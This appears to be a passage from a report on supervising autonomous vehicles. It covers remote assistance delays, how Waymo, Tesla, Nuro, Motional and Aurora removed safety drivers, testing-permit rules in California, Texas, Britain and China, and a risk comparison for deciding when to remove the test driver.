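California distinguishes a *remote driver*, who steers or brakes from elsewhere in real time, from a *remote assistant*, who gives the software advice or a new goal. Waymo uses assistants, who "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", the company said in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla allows its remote staff to drive at up to 10 mph as a last resort, according to techyes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026). The Tesla crashes into a fence at 8 mph and a barricade at 9 mph happened within that limit.

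Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Those delays are short enough for giving advice but would matter a great deal for emergency braking. In the earlier example of a car approaching a stationary lorry at 45 mph, a driver in the car intervened too late 12% of the time. If someone at a desk watched that one car continuously, had a remote brake and reacted just as fast, the delay in both directions would raise that share to about 23% from an American centre and 34% from one abroad. Half of all transmissions take longer than the median, so the true shares would probably be higher.

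Waymo does not have enough agents on duty for this kind of watching. About 70 cover some 3,000 robotaxis, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Senator Ed Markey objected that staff in the Philippines might have to intervene in a split second. At that ratio, agents in an American office could not be relied on to do so either. The software has to handle every emergency alone, and the agents help it afterwards or when it is stuck.

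A shared team can also run short of people when one event affects many cars at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco, many Waymo cars stood still in busy streets. SlashGear attributes this to their dependence on an internet connection.

Senator Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and none disclosed it. A report by his office (2026) argues that a car with nobody on board needs far stricter remote safeguards than one with a human backup at the wheel. Stricter rules for remote staff would do little about silent failures, though, because the staff would not know anything was wrong.

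### Waymo's long supervised phase

Waymo began running cars near Phoenix with an empty driver's seat in 2017, at first with an employee in the back, and opened a driverless service to the general public there in 2020. In between, it tried driverless operation on a small scale while test drivers supervised most of the driving. Its cars there drove 6.1 million miles with test drivers in 2019, but only 65,000 miles without them from January 2019 through September 2020.

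By October 2026 it had more than 4,000 driverless vehicles in commercial service and had driven 270 million driverless miles, according to a CNBC report reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026). With a record that long, the vehicles can be compared with human drivers without relying on how well test drivers did their job.

Two other companies took the same step in late 2026. Nuro took its drivers out of Lucid cars in the San Francisco Bay Area in November and planned to carry employees first and the public in early 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). Motional had carried passengers in Las Vegas since March with a person behind the wheel. When it removed that person in December, it limited the cars to downtown and selected pick-up points, according to The Straits Times'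 *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*.

Restricting the area where the vehicles operate reduces the risk to everyone. Carrying only employees protects other passengers from early software faults, but it doesn't protect pedestrians or other drivers.

### Tesla's passenger-seat monitors

Tesla started its Austin service in June 2025 with monitors who mostly sat in the front passenger seat, and gave its first public rides without them in January 2026. Electrek reported at the time that other Teslas followed some of these cars. If so, Tesla had moved the monitor to a following car on those rides instead of removing supervision.

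The change then took months to spread. In March, most of Tesla's robotaxis still carried a monitor, according to techyes. The whole Austin fleet did not appear to be running without monitors until August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, traces the evidence to two weeks of observations by RobotaxiTracker, a website run by a student rather than by Tesla. An announcement that a company has "removed" its monitors can therefore refer to a few cars or all of them, so a reviewer should ask what share of the miles were driven without a monitor on board.

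In September Tesla also opened rides in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and on 19 November it extended them to Dallas, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). By early October, Texas had authorised 169 Cybercabs and 420 Model Ys. If a serious fault appears, Tesla can put a test driver back behind the wheel of a Model Y the next day, but it would have to fit controls to a Cybercab first.

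All of Tesla's robotaxis in California still had drivers behind the wheel in autumn 2026. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* (2026) describes a nearly flawless ride in one, but gives the ride little weight because a car can drive confidently when someone is ready to correct it.

### Aurora puts a person back

Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in the spring of 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, said the truck maker, PACCAR, had asked for this because the trucks contained prototype parts. He maintained that the trucks could operate safely without the observer.

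The stated reason concerned the truck, not the driving software. Test drivers also guard against faults in the vehicle. But the explanation left unclear whether observers were free to take the wheel. If they were, Aurora was running supervised tests, and if they had orders to leave the controls alone, they added little protection.

Aurora had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026, according to 中财网's *Aurora二代无人驾驶硬件移除安全员加速规模商用* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The report says that the second generation of trucks, launched in July, could run without an observer, unlike the first. The total had passed 500,000 miles by October, but much of that distance was probably driven with someone in the cab, since most of it predates the new trucks. A reviewer would need to know how often an observer touched the controls before counting those miles as driverless.

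Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that by late October Aurora was hauling freight with nobody behind the wheel and planned to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. In July, PACCAR and Volvo were still reviewing operation without observers.

### California's two testing permits

California required a test driver behind the wheel from September 2014 and began to allow driverless testing in April 2018, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Driverless Vehicle Testing, Use OK in California* (2018). The rules of April 2026 require a company to test with a driver, then without one, before it applies to run a commercial service, with a separate permit for each stage.

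No permit covers a stage in between. The rules define the driver's seat as a position from which a person can perform the whole driving task, so a passenger seat with a stop button does not qualify. A company that wanted to copy Tesla's original Austin arrangement would need a driverless permit.

To get a permit, the maker of an ordinary car must complete 50,000 supervised miles. The maker of a heavy lorry must complete 500,000, up to 400,000 of which may be driven elsewhere. The company must report the past year's system failures, collisions and hard braking, and describe its safety case, which the department may ask outside experts to review. The company must also continuously check the car's communication link and have a plan in case the link is lost.

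The mileage alone proves little, because by the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a dangerous failure would show only that such failures happen less than about once every 17,000 miles. The decision therefore depends mostly on the safety case. Covington's *California’s new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the department decides what is sufficient and that the rules do not define an "unreasonable risk". The required data also do not include how many failures the test drivers missed, although the department can ask for more information.

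A company must keep its permit for testing with drivers as long as it holds the driverless one, which makes it easier to go back to using drivers. If it wants to change certain conditions, such as the days it operates, it must complete another 25,000 supervised miles for an ordinary car. The rules may change, since the Teamsters union has promised to challenge them in court and some politicians want to overturn them.

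### Texas, federal policy, Britain and China

Texas has allowed driverless cars since 2017 and does not require a supervised phase first. Under a law passed in 2025, a company needs state authorisation to carry passengers or freight commercially without a driver. The company must declare, among other things, that the vehicle can obey traffic law and can reach a minimal risk condition if the software fails. The state can withdraw the authorisation, but does not require a set number of supervised miles to grant it. Where Tesla's drivers sit probably depends more on the difference between Texas's and California's rules than on any difference in the software.

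No US federal rule requires a test driver in an automated car. NHTSA sets standards for the vehicle and can investigate defects. After the Cybercab's launch, the agency asked Tesla for evidence that the car met federal safety standards. Federal trucking rules rely on a driver for tasks besides driving, such as putting warning triangles behind a broken-down truck. In 2026 the federal trucking regulator allowed driverless trucks to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, over the objections of truckers' and safety groups.

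In Britain, the government's *Code of Practice: automated vehicle trialling* calls for a driver or safety operator who is ready and able to take control. This person may supervise remotely if they can still intervene. Companies should also prepare a safety case and publish a summary of it. The code is not law, but a court may consider whether a company followed it. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a way for vehicles to operate with no driver at all. A vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, at least to the standard of careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government announced that permits for pilot passenger services without a safety driver would be available from spring 2026, before the full system starts in the second half of 2027. In October 2026, Waymo still listed London as a planned launch.

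In China, by contrast, local regulators have set the steps for removing the driver. In Beijing's test zone, companies could move the safety operator to the front passenger seat in 2022, then to the back seat, and in 2023 out of the car. Each move needed a separate approval, so the regulator could stop the process at any step. But as the roadworks example shows, someone in the passenger seat cannot correct the steering, so even the first move removes much of the protection.

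### What regulators did with the safety board's recommendations

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB (2019) made recommendations to address inattentive test drivers. It asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company that tests on public roads, and to judge whether the company's plan had adequate safeguards, including monitoring of driver engagement. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing driver inattentiveness, and to have experts evaluate the application before granting a permit. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same.

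NHTSA (2020) declined to make the assessments compulsory, saying that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to improve safety and transparency. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement, and asked the NTSB to record this as an acceptable response. The lack of agreement was a fair reason not to grade the assessments but a weaker reason not to collect them, because a regulator doesn't need an agreed scale to check whether a company monitors its drivers at all.

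The assessments were still voluntary in 2026. According to Covington, companies have tended to submit general descriptions of their products, and NHTSA does not comment on them.

California's new rules come closer to what the NTSB wanted because they require a safety case and allow for expert review. Still, none of the 14 subjects that the safety case must cover is specifically the test driver's attention. Companies must describe how they will reduce fatigue in remote drivers, but the only similar requirement for test drivers in the car is a limit on hours for those in heavy vehicles, so a company could comply with the kind of supervision that Uber had in 2018.

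### Leaving too early and staying too long

The case for keeping the driver is that even a poor safeguard prevents some failures. In the earlier example of nearly finished software, the driver misses one dangerous failure in five. Removing the driver would raise the rate of unprevented failures fivefold, from one every 500,000 miles to one every 100,000. Most of the people exposed to that increase are pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to take part.

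The opposing argument is that the driver makes the software look better than it is. In the same example, a company that judged its software by the results of supervised driving would think it five times safer than it was. The company might expand its fleet on that basis, or delay fitting independent emergency braking because someone was already in the seat. Test drivers also cause some harm themselves, as the Waymo driver did by swerving into a motorcyclist's path.

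These arguments can be put into one comparison. With *f* again standing for dangerous failures per mile and *m* for the miss probability, the driver prevents *f* × (1 − *m*) failures per mile. If the driver's own interventions cause *h* equally serious incidents per mile, having the driver on board reduces the risk only while:

*f* × (1 − *m*) > *h*

Suppose the driver causes one such incident every million miles. With the nearly finished software, the driver prevents one failure every 125,000 miles, so the public is much safer with the driver on board. If the software improves until it fails once every 2 million miles, the driver prevents one failure every 2.5 million miles and does more harm than good.

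That comparison alone does not justify removing the driver. A driver who misses every failure prevents no harm, so the company could pass this test however bad its software was. The software, including its automatic fallback, must also be safe enough without the driver's help. If the drivers have become unreliable and the software does not yet meet that standard, the company should fix the supervision or stop testing on public roads.

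A company that removes the driver from the driver's seat should decide beforehand which events would require putting one back, such as a collision the software should have avoided or a major software update. It should also keep enough trained drivers and cars with working controls to put drivers back the same day.
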